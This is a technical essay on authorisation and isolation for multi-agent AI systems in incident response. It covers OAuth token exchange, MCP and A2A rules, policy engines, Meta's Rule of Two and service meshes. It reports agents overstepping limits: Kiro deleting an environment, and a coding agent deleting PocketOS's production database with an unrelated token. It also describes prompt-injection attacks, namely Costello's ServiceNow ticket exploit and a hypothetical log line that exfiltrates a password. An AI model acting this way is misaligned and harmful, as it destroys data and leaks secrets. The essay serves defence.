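Checking for a subset is easy here because all three services use the same names for permissions. Jones and colleagues leave the meaning of each scope to the service that uses it, so a purchased database tool might have a single scope called `query`. Somebody has to decide whether `query` is narrower than `db.stats.read`. If the tool also accepts `query` for reading invoices, permissions have widened along the chain even though every token is valid.

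The standard also lets the database tool base its decision only on the subject, the other main fields and the current actor. It must treat earlier actors in the history as information only. A rule such as "the triage agent may never start a production rollback" therefore belongs in the authorisation server, which can refuse the exchange. The `may_act` field names the party that may act for the subject. If the token sent to the diagnosis agent lists only that agent in this field, the server can refuse to exchange it for anyone else.

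*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, posted to a mailing list by an unnamed contributor in February 2026, argues that a compromised agent could combine tokens from separate tasks into a signed but false delegation history, because the steps nested in it are not signed individually. An investigator should therefore compare the history with the authorisation server's log of token exchanges.

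### What happens without the chain

Suppose the diagnosis agent doesn't use the engineer's token and logs in to the database with its own service account. The database then records all of the agent's queries under "diagnosis-agent", whoever requested them. To find the request behind an odd query, an investigator has to match timestamps across several logs, which may be impossible if two incidents happened at the same time.

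In practice, the record is often worse than this. An August draft from the IETF (2026), which maintains many internet standards, describes deployments in which all of an installation's agents share one credential.

A missing audience check causes a different failure. Suppose the diagnosis agent sends the triage agent's token straight to the database tool, and the tool accepts it because the signature is valid. The call works, so the engineers may not notice the mistake. But any service that accepts tokens meant for other services is open to replay. An attacker who compromises a minor logging service can collect the tokens agents send it and present them to the database.

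The failure most specific to multi-agent systems occurs when an agent with few permissions gets a more powerful agent to act for it. Aaron Costello of AppOmni demonstrated this in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product (The Hacker News, November 2025). This is separate from the account-linking flaw he found in ServiceNow's software.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents where only an administrator could use them. One categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he opened a ticket and used its description to tell any agent reading it to first copy the contents of another, confidential ticket into this one, and to find other agents if it couldn't do so alone.

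When the administrator asked for the ticket to be categorised, the first agent recruited the second, and the confidential text appeared in the low-privileged user's ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email data out of the system. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

The attack worked because the agents ran with the authority of the administrator who started the task, not that of the user who wrote the ticket. Three default settings also let the agents find each other: the language model supported agent discovery, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and each published agent was discoverable. Costello told The Hacker News that this was expected behaviour, not a bug in the AI. ServiceNow confirmed that it was intended and clarified its documentation.

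AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but ServiceNow confirmed the basic finding, which makes it fairly reliable. The demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would succeed or how many customers had agents set up this way.

A narrow scope could have prevented the theft. If the first agent had received permission only to read the new ticket and set its category, and the second could receive no more than that, the platform would have refused the request to read the confidential ticket. Recording the chain would not have prevented the theft, because the administrator did start the task. Costello advises putting agents with different duties in separate teams and having a person approve each use of a powerful tool.

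### Withdrawing authority during a task

Cancelling the engineer's original token after the agents have started work may not stop them, because token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Jones and colleagues leave it to each deployment to pass revocations down the chain. In the 02:00 incident, the database tool could keep accepting the third token until 02:05 even if the engineer cancelled the first at 02:04.

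Copied bearer tokens are another difficulty because they keep working after a compromised agent is shut down. DPoP addresses this by tying the token to the agent's key and requiring a proof signed with that key for each request. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key in the token. The proof contains the request's web address and type, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks the proof against the fingerprint and rejects proofs that are old or have already been used.

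With DPoP, stopping the diagnosis agent and destroying its key also disables any tokens copied from its logs. An attacker who controls the running agent can still use it to sign proofs, including extra ones to save for later. The service can limit the use of saved proofs by requiring each proof to include a recent random value supplied by the service.

To withdraw authority from an agent that is still running, the company has to notify the services that accept the agent's tokens. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines signed messages for this, including one for the end of a session. The identity provider sends the message, and each subscribed service verifies it and determines its own response. A service can match the message to the agent's token only if the token still identifies the engineer or the session, which it doesn't if the agent logged in with its own account.

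During the repair later that night, the engineer approves some configuration edits, and the remediation agent receives a token for the deployment tools that expires at 02:50. At 02:44 the engineer sees that the edits are making things worse and withdraws the approval. The withdrawal reaches the deployment tools 3 seconds later. Several copies of the tools share the work, and each reloads its list of cancelled tokens every 15 seconds.

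If $r$ is the token's remaining lifetime, $d$ the delivery time and $c$ the longest wait for a reload, the agent can go on sending commands for up to

$$W = \min(r,\; d + c) = \min(360,\; 3 + 15) = 18 \text{ seconds.}$$

At one command every two seconds, the agent can send 9 more edits. A service that doesn't subscribe to the messages would accept the agent's token for the full six minutes, enough time for 180 edits.

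Some effects last beyond the 18 seconds. A rollback that the agent started at 02:44:17 may run for several minutes, unless the deployment tools can stop it safely. The agent could also have scheduled a job for 03:00, which the scheduler would run under its own identity. So the engineer has to look for unfinished and scheduled work after withdrawing a token.

The deployment tools could close most of the gap by checking with the authorisation server before every command that the token is still valid. But then the remediation agent could not repair anything while that server was down. A reasonable compromise is to check only before commands that are hard to undo, such as deletions, and rely on CAEP messages for the rest.

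### The rules in the two agent protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's side runs a client, which connects to a server for each tool or group of tools. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced, connects agents to other agents. In the invoicing company, the triage agent might use A2A to reach the diagnosis agent, which might use MCP to reach the database tool.

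According to Errico, Ngiam and Sojan's *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), the first version of MCP had no authentication, and its designers added OAuth support only in March 2025. They cite a count by the security firm Knostic of over 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without authentication. All three work for companies that sell security or MCP products, but readers can see in the specification that authentication is optional.

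Authorisation is still optional in the version of 28 July 2026. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) rules, a server that runs as a local process should take its credentials from its environment. For a server reached over the web, the usual sequence is as follows:

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses and replies with the address of a document about its authorisation server, and preferably with the scopes the client needs.
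2. The client finds the authorisation server and identifies itself.
3. The client opens a browser, where a person approves the access. The request includes a `resource` field that names the MCP server.
4. The client exchanges the resulting code for an access token. It has to supply a one-time secret that it created earlier, so a thief can't use the code alone.
5. The client sends the token with every request, and the server checks that the token was meant for it.

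The last check prevents a service from accepting a token issued for another. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from forwarding a client's token to another service and requires it to obtain a separate one. This stops the replay attack but doesn't preserve the delegation chain, because a server can comply by using a token for its own service account. If the company wants the engineer's name to reach the database, it has to require token exchange as well.

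The confused-deputy rule in the same document covers a narrower case than Costello's. It applies to an MCP server that uses one fixed client identity to connect many clients to an outside service. If a user has already approved that identity, the service might not ask again, and an attacker's client could benefit from the earlier approval. The server must therefore obtain the user's consent for each newly registered client, but the rule does not stop one agent from recruiting another.

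Scopes can also grow during a task. If a token lacks a permission, the server should name the missing scope, and a client acting for a user should request a new token. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, the client should ask for the new scope along with everything it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access partway through its work. An agent that handles ten incidents in one run could therefore finish with the permissions for all ten. Starting a new authorisation for each incident avoids this build-up.

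The July version of the Model Context Protocol makes authority simpler to withdraw. According to *Key Changes* (2026), the protocol no longer has its own sessions. Each request carries its own token, so a server can detect a cancelled token whenever the agent calls.

A2A leaves more of the work to the company. An agent publishes a card that describes its skills and the kinds of credential it accepts. The calling agent obtains a suitable credential outside the protocol and sends it with each request, and the receiving agent decides what the caller may do. The publisher can sign the card to protect it from tampering, but the signature doesn't show that the engineer authorised a particular task. Otsuka and colleagues consider A2A only a partial solution because it leaves identity and authorisation to other protocols and has gaps in token lifetime, scope and consent.

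Both protocols can carry the tokens in the worked example, but neither produces that chain by itself. The browser step in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an especially poor fit for an agent that an alert starts at 02:00. In their latest roadmap, MCP's maintainers acknowledge that callers are increasingly agents that run without their user present or pass narrower authority to sub-agents. They plan to finalise support for DPoP and define a standard delegation path that includes token exchange.

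### Drafts at the IETF

RFC 8693 is an approved standard. Most newer work on agents is in Internet-Drafts, which their writers can change or abandon at any time and which expire after about six months unless renewed.

The drafts closest to practical use concern calls between organisations. Suppose the diagnosis agent needs logs from an outside vendor with its own authorisation server. Under the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, the invoicing company's identity provider issues a signed statement about the engineer, addressed to the vendor's authorisation server, which checks the statement and issues its own access token.

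This draft builds on an earlier one about linking identities across domains, and MCP has adopted it as Enterprise-Managed Authorization (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The extension, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes as stable, lets a company's administrators connect staff to approved servers centrally, so users no longer approve each server themselves. Central approval should reduce careless consent, but a mistake in the administrators' policy affects everyone the policy covers.

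In July, the IETF (2026) posted a draft that deals more directly with agents. It describes an Agent Identity Management System, a conceptual model in which agents reuse SPIFFE, OAuth and the signalling framework on which CAEP is built. Under this model, when an agent acts for a user, services should use the user's context in their decisions and record it in audit trails. Otsuka and colleagues noted in April that an earlier version had unfinished security sections.

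The August draft on shared credentials applies this model to agent platforms that call other companies' online services, so that each agent can have its own credential with those services. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the `act` field. Existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent this field across token types, so a chain may change form as it passes between systems. The April draft was set to expire on 1 November 2026.

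Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single delegation well but does not support longer chains, and they call the lack of a standard for verifying such chains the central accountability gap. Their judgment seems right for chains that cross several organisations, but it is too pessimistic for the invoicing company, which runs one authorisation server and can make every agent use it.

### Valid authority for the wrong action

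Even a perfect delegation chain doesn't prevent an agent from misusing the authority it has. Suppose a malicious instruction in a log line causes the diagnosis agent to request the same resource-intensive database statistics a thousand times. Every token names engineer-7 and has the correct audience, and `db.stats.read` permits each request. The database slows down for both tenants, and the log shows that the engineer authorised the work, even though the investigation the engineer authorised did not include these repeated requests.

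A more specific token can reduce the problem. The remediation agent's token could permit one rollback of one named release, rather than any rollback, and the deployment tools could reject everything else. This works when the engineer knows the right repair before issuing the token. An investigation is harder to restrict because the diagnosis agent decides what to look at next from what it has just read. The engineer can limit the number of queries and the data they reach, but the agent can still use a valid token to make a useless or harmful query within those limits.

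## What should each agent be allowed to do?

A token shows how much of the engineer's authority an agent has received for one task. The company also needs limits on each agent that apply no matter who makes the request, because a tired engineer may give an agent more authority than the task requires.

### Roles, attributes and the policy engine

With role-based access control (RBAC), the diagnosis and monitoring agents could share a role such as "telemetry reader", which carries a list of permissions. An agent with several roles has the permissions of all of them. If the company adds a second diagnosis agent, it assigns the existing role instead of copying a list of permissions.

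Roles become awkward when a permission depends on circumstances. The invoicing company might want the remediation agent to restart a service only during an incident that affects it. With roles alone, the company needs a separate role for every combination of circumstances. Four kinds of agent, three environments and two tenants require 24 roles, and 200 tenants would require 2,400.

Attribute-based access control replaces most of these roles with rules about the agent, the action, its target and the situation. One rule can cover every tenant:

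```
allow restart if
  agent.role = "remediation"
  and incident.status = "open"
  and service in incident.affected_services
  and service.environment = incident.environment
```

The agent's role is still one attribute among several, and the weak point is the source of the others. If the triage agent fills in `affected_services`, someone who deceives it can expand the set of services the remediation agent may restart. Facts such as a service's environment should therefore come from an inventory that no agent can edit.

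A policy engine is a program that evaluates these rules at the moment of action:

1. The remediation agent sends a command to the deployment tools, with its certificate and token.
2. A checkpoint in front of the tools holds the command and sends the engine the agent's identity, the user's identity, the action and its arguments.
3. The engine looks up the remaining attributes, applies the rules and returns "allow", "refuse" or "ask a person".
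4. The checkpoint enforces the answer and logs it.

The engine decides without a language model, so text in a log may lead the agent to request a deletion but can't make the engine allow it. The engine should refuse anything that no rule permits, and the checkpoint should refuse everything if the engine stops responding. For such outages, the on-call engineer needs an emergency account that works without the engine.

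Fixed rules may still be too rigid for agents. In a concept paper, NIST asks whether authorisation policies should adapt in real time, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST also lists Next Generation Access Control, a standard for attribute-based rules, as a possible foundation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*. Attribute-based rules already adapt to facts, such as an incident closing. But letting a language model loosen the rules when a request sounds reasonable would expose the policy engine to prompt injection.

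### Three permissions for every action

The invoicing company's permissions might look like this:

| Agent | May read | May do | May never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alerts, logs | Open and group incidents | Query databases, change production |
| Diagnosis | Logs, metrics, traces, source code, deployment history, database statistics | Write reports | Change production, read stored secrets |
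| Remediation | Diagnosis reports, state of services | Restart services, roll back deployments, edit listed settings | Delete data or backups, change permissions |
| Monitoring | Telemetry, other agents' messages and tool calls | Pause the remediation agent, wake the engineer | Make repairs, edit logs |
| Second-level monitor | The monitoring agent's reports and activity | Alert the engineer | Change production |

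These are the agents' own limits. An action should pass only if the user, the agent and the tool may all perform it. If $U$ is the set of actions the user may take, $G$ the set the agent may take and $T$ the set the tool accepts, the engine permits action $x$ only when

$$x \in U \cap G \cap T.$$

| Request | User | Agent | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer asks the remediation agent to roll back the export service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
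| The engineer asks the remediation agent to delete an old backup | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| A support worker for tenant A asks the diagnosis agent for tenant B's logs | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| The engineer asks the remediation agent to restore last year's release, but the tool accepts only the last three | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

For this check, the token carries the user's permissions, which the company should narrow at each step of the delegation chain. In the 02:00 incident, the triage agent's token included permission to read database statistics. The agent could pass that permission on but couldn't use it, because its own role doesn't include reading those statistics.

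Sometimes an alert starts the work, so there is no user. If the engine counts a missing user as a "yes", only two checks remain. The company could instead create an account for automatic incidents, with a named owner and a short list of permissions that might include restarting services but not editing their settings.

### Why roles for people fit agents badly

The quickest way to set an agent's permissions ($G$) is to copy those of the person it works for ($U$), but then $G = U$ and the agent's part of the rule has no effect.

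Because getting access takes time, companies tend to grant employees more than they need on most days and rely on their judgement to leave the rest unused. Michael Scott, security chief at the data-access company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that agents deserve less trust than their users and shouldn't inherit all their access. An agent may work for several employees with different permissions, create another agent to do part of a task, or pursue its goal in a way nobody foresaw when granting access. Immuta profits from this view, but an outage at Amazon illustrates it.

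In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro resolve a problem without intervening. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder. The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to TechRadar in *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, which notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people.

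Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier made a narrower claim to the newspaper, that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service".

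Both sides agree that the engineer's role was too broad, which is the most important point here. Amazon is right that a person or a script could have done the same damage with the same permissions. But the role only made the deletion possible, and it was the agent that decided to delete an environment in order to fix it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which restores the check that the employees said was missing.

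Excessive access seems to be common. 1Password, which sells tools for managing credentials, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 71% of all respondents said their agents could reach sensitive information, and agents at about four in ten organisations reached data they weren't approved to access. 40% of developers gave agents access that persisted after the task. A third of the developers who use agents reported a breach or security incident tied to overprivileged non-human identities, a category that also includes ordinary service accounts. This is a vendor's survey of what people believe about their own systems, and many of them may not know what their agents can reach.

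### A database deleted in nine seconds

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software runs car-rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes the incident, which took nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, the test environment, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an API token in an unrelated file and sent one deletion request. The volume held production data, and the backups Crane could see were deleted with it.

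The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the central facts. The agent used a long-lived token from the user's machine, and the API deleted the volume at once, although the same action in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway later recovered all the data. It keeps separate disaster backups off site, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Crane's account predates the recovery, as does early coverage such as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, which reported the backups as wiped.

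The two accounts conflict on permissions. Crane created the token to manage web domains, and he complains that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that this token had the broadest access available and that narrower ones existed, including tokens tied to a single project and environment. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. The tokens he lists resolve Crane's complaint about environments, but Crane seems to be right about operations. The only option Abdelwahab describes with granular permissions is meant for third-party apps, so a project token might still have allowed deletions within its project.

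Crane quotes a written "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a language model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. It does show that the rules were instructions in a prompt and that nothing outside the model enforced them.

The three-way rule alone wouldn't have protected PocketOS, because the token belonged to Crane's account and the API couldn't detect that an agent was using it. The invoicing company should therefore write good rules and also keep engineers' keys off the machines that run its agents.

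### Harmless permissions that become dangerous together

PocketOS lost its database through a single excessive permission. Harm can also come from two permissions that each look reasonable.

Suppose the diagnosis agent can read configuration files to see what changed in a deployment. One of the files contains the password for the invoice database, contrary to the company's policy. The agent cannot send anything out, so the mistake does little harm. An engineer later gives the agent a tool for fetching web pages so that it can check suppliers' status pages. The tool would also be fairly safe if the agent had no access to secrets.

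A user at tenant B types an instruction into a form, and the instruction ends up in an error log. It tells the agent to fetch a page from the attacker's website with the database password added to the end of the URL. The agent complies, and the attacker reads the password in the website's access log. The agent has changed nothing, and both of its tools count as read-only.

The three-way rule allows both calls because it examines each action separately. The policy engine can close this gap by recording what an agent has done. For example, once the agent has opened a file that may contain secrets, the engine can block all web requests until the agent restarts with an empty context. Having a tool log in to the database on the agent's behalf is safer still, because the language model never receives the password.

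In a multi-agent system, the two permissions can cause a leak even if they belong to different agents. The diagnosis agent could copy the password into its report, and another agent that posts updates to a public status page could publish it. Checking each agent's permissions separately would miss this risk. When checking for it, the company should treat agents that exchange free text as one agent with all their permissions combined.

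A team with 40 permissions has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 sets of three, so checking every combination by hand is impractical. An engineer can instead label each permission by the kind of danger it contributes and check combinations of labels.

### Meta's Rule of Two and the remediation agent

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses three such labels:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
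- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's rule is that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. The reasoning is that an attacker needs all three, so removing any one breaks the attack. An agent that needs all three, and can't start a new session with a fresh context, shouldn't operate without supervision, either through human approval or another reliable form of validation.

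The first property is hard to avoid. Help Net Security reports that 47% of developers in 1Password's survey said an agent had taken an unintended action after following instructions embedded in a web page, document, email or tool output.

The invoicing company's remediation agent appears to have all three. It reads reports that may repeat customers' text, it has access to production, and it changes production. The company could remove one of the properties:

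| Property removed | New arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent receives a form with fixed choices of service, repair and release, and no free text | It can't make repairs that the form doesn't offer |
| B | The agent works on a copy of the system without customer data | It can't repair production |
| C | The agent drafts the repair and an engineer runs it | Repairs wait for a person |

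Meta's nearest example is an agent that writes and runs code across a company's internal systems. It keeps B and C, and the company removes A by filtering the agent's data by author. That filter wouldn't suit the diagnosis agent, because the log lines that contain customers' text are often the ones that explain the fault. The form is a better fit because it would keep new instructions from reaching the remediation agent. An attacker could still deceive the diagnosis agent into selecting the wrong repair, which might cause a needless rollback.

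The form also deals with a loophole that appears when a company applies the rule to each agent separately. The diagnosis agent has A and B, and the remediation agent would have B and C if the company classed reports from colleagues as trusted. Both would then satisfy the rule, yet a hostile log line could still cause a production change by passing through a free-text report. Meta writes about single agents in a session, but it tells developers to focus on breaking the path from A through B to C, which in a team of agents runs through their messages.

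The rule has two limits for operations work. First, it permits an agent with only B and C, and such an agent could have deleted the PocketOS database, since nothing in Crane's account suggests that an attacker's text misled the agent that did. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't solve. Second, Meta expects the rule to fit background processes poorly where human approval is disruptive or ineffective, as it is for a repair at 02:00.

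### Limiting what a write agent can do

Separating read agents from write agents helps only if the read tools can't write. A database tool described as "read-only" may pass any statement to the server, including a deletion. The company should therefore give the diagnosis agent a database account without permission to change data.

With a command allowlist, an agent can run only the commands on the list. A list of forbidden commands is weaker, because there are many ways to delete a file and the agent may find one that the list omits. The allowlist should also restrict each command's arguments. A remediation agent that may "edit configuration" can turn off logging, but it can do much less damage if it may only set the export service's connection limit between 10 and 100. The allowlist should not include a general command line, because the agent could use it to run commands that aren't on the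 list.

In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published practices for organisations that train and evaluate agents. The practices include least privilege and strict allowlists for network destinations (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). The agencies tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That is a sensible assumption in production too, where an agent may treat an unused permission as a way to finish its task.

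Temporary elevation gives an agent write access only when needed. The remediation agent starts with read access. When an incident opens, it requests ten minutes of permission to roll back the export service. The policy engine checks the incident record, not the agent's explanation, and issues a token that expires automatically. With twelve such incidents a month, the agent would have write access for two hours out of 720, or about 0.3% of the time.

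That percentage overstates the protection against a patient attacker. A user at tenant B who can overload the export service can choose when the agent receives its permissions by causing an incident. Temporary elevation works much better against stolen credentials and mistakes during unrelated work.

Making actions reversible reduces the damage when the other limits fail. *Undoable volume deletes* (Railway, 2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through Railway's API would remain recoverable for 48 hours. Railway now also delays deleting backups. Abdelwahab describes the approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

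The invoicing company could apply the same delay to deletions of its own data, as long as the agents have no permission to shorten it. The delay wouldn't help if an agent overwrote every invoice total with zero, because restoring the totals requires earlier versions of the records. If an agent discloses tenant A's records to tenant B, nothing can undo the disclosure.

### When a person should approve

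Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo. Crane proposes that destructive operations require a confirmation the agent can't complete itself, such as one sent to a person by text message. Each approval should cover one exact command, and the policy engine, rather than the agent, should describe its target and expected effect. If nobody answers the request, it should expire and the command shouldn't run.

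Meta lists "a user blindly confirming a warning" as one way a design that follows its rule can still fail, but does not say how often this happens. It is likely when harmful requests are rare. Suppose the remediation agent makes 40 requests a week and one in 500 is harmful. The engineer will see a harmful request about once every twelve weeks. Someone who approves everything without reading will be right 99.8% of the time, so nothing in the daily work will correct the habit.

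The remedy is to ask the engineer for approval less often. If the policy engine allows restarts and recent rollbacks automatically, the engineer might receive two requests a week and have time to read both. The company can also check whether the engineer is reading requests by occasionally submitting a harmful one that the tools will not carry out, and recording whether the engineer rejects it. Approving a long request within two seconds is another sign that the engineer did not read it.

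### NIST's planned control overlays

There is no official list of controls for agents yet. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adapts a selection of them to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among five proposed use cases, but has no draft overlay for either. The project was called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" until October.

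In January, NIST planned to cover both kinds of agent system in the last of five volumes and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. This plan appears in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast outcomes from past data). In May, a NIST manager said work on overlays for agents had started, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

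The January outline includes sample text for control AC-06, least privilege, under which an organisation identifies the minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines". This carries over easily to agents. Dangerous combinations of permissions across several agents are harder to cover in a catalogue of individual controls. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* distinguishes multi-agent systems mainly by their agents' coordinated actions, and leaves open whether an organisation should assess permissions for each agent or for the whole group.

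## What does a service mesh isolate, and what does it let through?

The policy engine can block a harmful command from the remediation agent, but the company also wants to keep most programs from contacting that agent. On many cluster networks, any program can connect to any other, so an intruder in the export service could send the remediation agent a false repair report. The proxies of a service mesh can prevent this by verifying each caller's identity and enforcing rules on which programs may connect.

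### The mTLS handshake

When the diagnosis agent sends a report to the remediation agent, their proxies set up the connection:

1. The diagnosis agent's proxy picks a random secret $a$ and sends $g^a$, where $g$ is a public value. The remediation agent's proxy picks $b$ and replies with $g^b$. Both can compute $g^{ab}$, from which they derive the session's encryption keys. An eavesdropper who has seen $g^a$ and $g^b$ can't feasibly work out $g^{ab}$.
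2. The remediation agent's proxy sends its certificate and signs a hash of the handshake so far with its private key. The diagnosis agent's proxy checks the certificate against the trust bundle and the signature against the certificate's public key.
3. The diagnosis agent's proxy sends its own certificate and signature, and the other proxy makes the same checks.
4. The remediation agent's proxy reads the caller's identity from the certificate and hands it to the policy check.
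5. If a rule allows the diagnosis agent to connect, the report passes through, encrypted so that the receiver can detect any alteration.

A thief who has copied only the certificate cannot produce the signature without the private key. Replaying an old signature also fails, because that signature covers the random values of an earlier handshake. On an ordinary website, only the server proves its identity this way, and the client then sends a password or a bearer token. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) recommends mTLS between agents so that the receiver verifies the sender before it processes any content.

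The fourth step is useful only if someone writes a rule. In Istio, an open-source service mesh, a service with no rules accepts every caller. Istio's *Security Best Practices* warns that mTLS alone lets anyone with a valid certificate reach the service.

### A proxy for each agent or for each machine

In Istio's older design, a proxy called a sidecar runs beside each agent in the same pod, a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together. In the newer ambient mode, all pods on a machine share one proxy, ztunnel, without having to share an identity. Tigera's *Sidecarless mTLS in Kubernetes* explains that ztunnel obtains a separate certificate for each workload identity and uses the calling pod's own identity in the handshake.

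The designs differ in what an attacker gains from a break-in, which Istio's *Security Model* sets out for each component:

| What the attacker controls | With sidecars | In ambient mode |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's pod | The agent's private key and its proxy | The agent's connections, but not its key or proxy |
| One proxy | The agent beside it | The keys of every workload on that machine |
| A whole machine | Every workload on it | Every workload on it |

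A compromised machine therefore exposes the same identities in both designs, so keeping the triage and remediation agents on separate machines helps in either.

Ambient mode helps more than a sidecar when an attacker takes over a single agent. With a sidecar, the attacker can copy the agent's key and use it elsewhere until the certificate expires, whereas in ambient mode they can send traffic as the agent only while they control its pod. The difference matters most for agents that can run code, because an attacker who plants instructions in a log can't easily extract a key through a tool that only reads metrics.

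The drawback is that the shared proxy, ztunnel, is a more valuable target. Jackson, Kohavi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Ambient Mode Security Deep Dive* that attackers are less likely to break it, because most past vulnerabilities in Envoy, the proxy that Istio uses as a sidecar, were in code that interprets web requests, and ztunnel has no such code. They add that a serious flaw in one sidecar probably exists in all of them. They work for companies that helped build ambient mode, but an outside audit gives their argument some support. Box (2025) reports in *Istio publishes results of ztunnel security audit* that the auditors found no vulnerabilities in ztunnel's code and made three recommendations about matters such as testing and software supply.

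### Red Hat's Kagenti deployment

Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* (2026), a blog post by the engineer Roy Belio, describes two weeks of running agents on Kagenti, an early-stage platform that uses SPIFFE identities and Istio's ambient mode. Belio deployed a coordinator, a worker and a critic in one namespace, a named section of a Kubernetes cluster. The configuration had three parts:

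- Agents in the namespace could connect to one another.
- Kagenti's control software, the gateway and Istio could connect to the agents.
- Every connection had to use mTLS.

To test the rules, Belio started a pod in an unauthorised namespace and tried to call an agent. The proxy reset the connection before the pod could make a web request, so the agent received none of the caller's message. Calls from inside the agents' namespace and from Kagenti's control software went through as intended.

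The test succeeded, but the rule was coarse. It leaves all six directed connections among the three agents open, so a compromised critic could send instructions to the coordinator. The invoicing company has four agents in its production domain and needs only three of the 12 possible directed connections among them: triage to diagnosis, diagnosis to remediation, and monitoring to remediation. A rule for the whole namespace would permit nine unnecessary connections. Istio rules can name individual service accounts, so the company can list only the three connections it needs.

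Belio found the audit trail harder to set up than the encryption. The agents sent traces to the wrong port, and the collector dropped them without an error message. After Belio fixed that, a filter discarded some of the remaining traces because they lacked the expected labels. Although the mesh was working, an investigator would have found no record of what the agents did.

To run several agents together, Belio also had to write each agent's address into the others' configuration by hand, and there was no built-in way to sequence tasks or handle failures across agents. Changing an agent's software version in Kagenti's settings didn't change the running agent, so a vulnerable version could keep running after an engineer believed they had replaced it. A later release added agent discovery and signature checks on the cards agents use to describe themselves.

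The choice of agent framework also affected security. Belio tried two frameworks, Goose and BeeAI. Goose had no server for A2A messages, so Belio wrote 325 lines of code to provide one. That code started a new process for each request and stored sessions in files, which could allow command injection and access to files outside the intended folder. BeeAI needed 40 lines and avoided both risks. A mesh would not protect the Goose version from a malicious request sent by a permitted peer.

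### Rules on connections, requests and tool calls

A connection rule lets the diagnosis agent reach the database tool and keeps the triage agent away from it. Such a rule can't distinguish reading statistics from deleting a table if both requests travel over the same connection. Finer rules need a proxy that examines more of the traffic:

| Rule | What the proxy can examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
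| Connection | Caller's identity, namespace, address and port | Only the diagnosis agent may connect to the database tool |
| Request | Also the web method, path and headers | The agent may read `/stats` but not delete anything |
| Tool call | Also the tool's name and arguments | The agent may set the export service to between 2 and 10 copies |

In ambient mode, ztunnel enforces only connection rules. Request rules require an additional proxy called a waypoint. Belio reports that ztunnel ignores a rule limiting HTTP methods, which would leave the service open. According to Istio's *Use Layer 4 security policy*, ztunnel should refuse the connection altogether. Istio's documentation is the better guide to what the software is meant to do, but an engineer should test what it actually does by sending a forbidden request.

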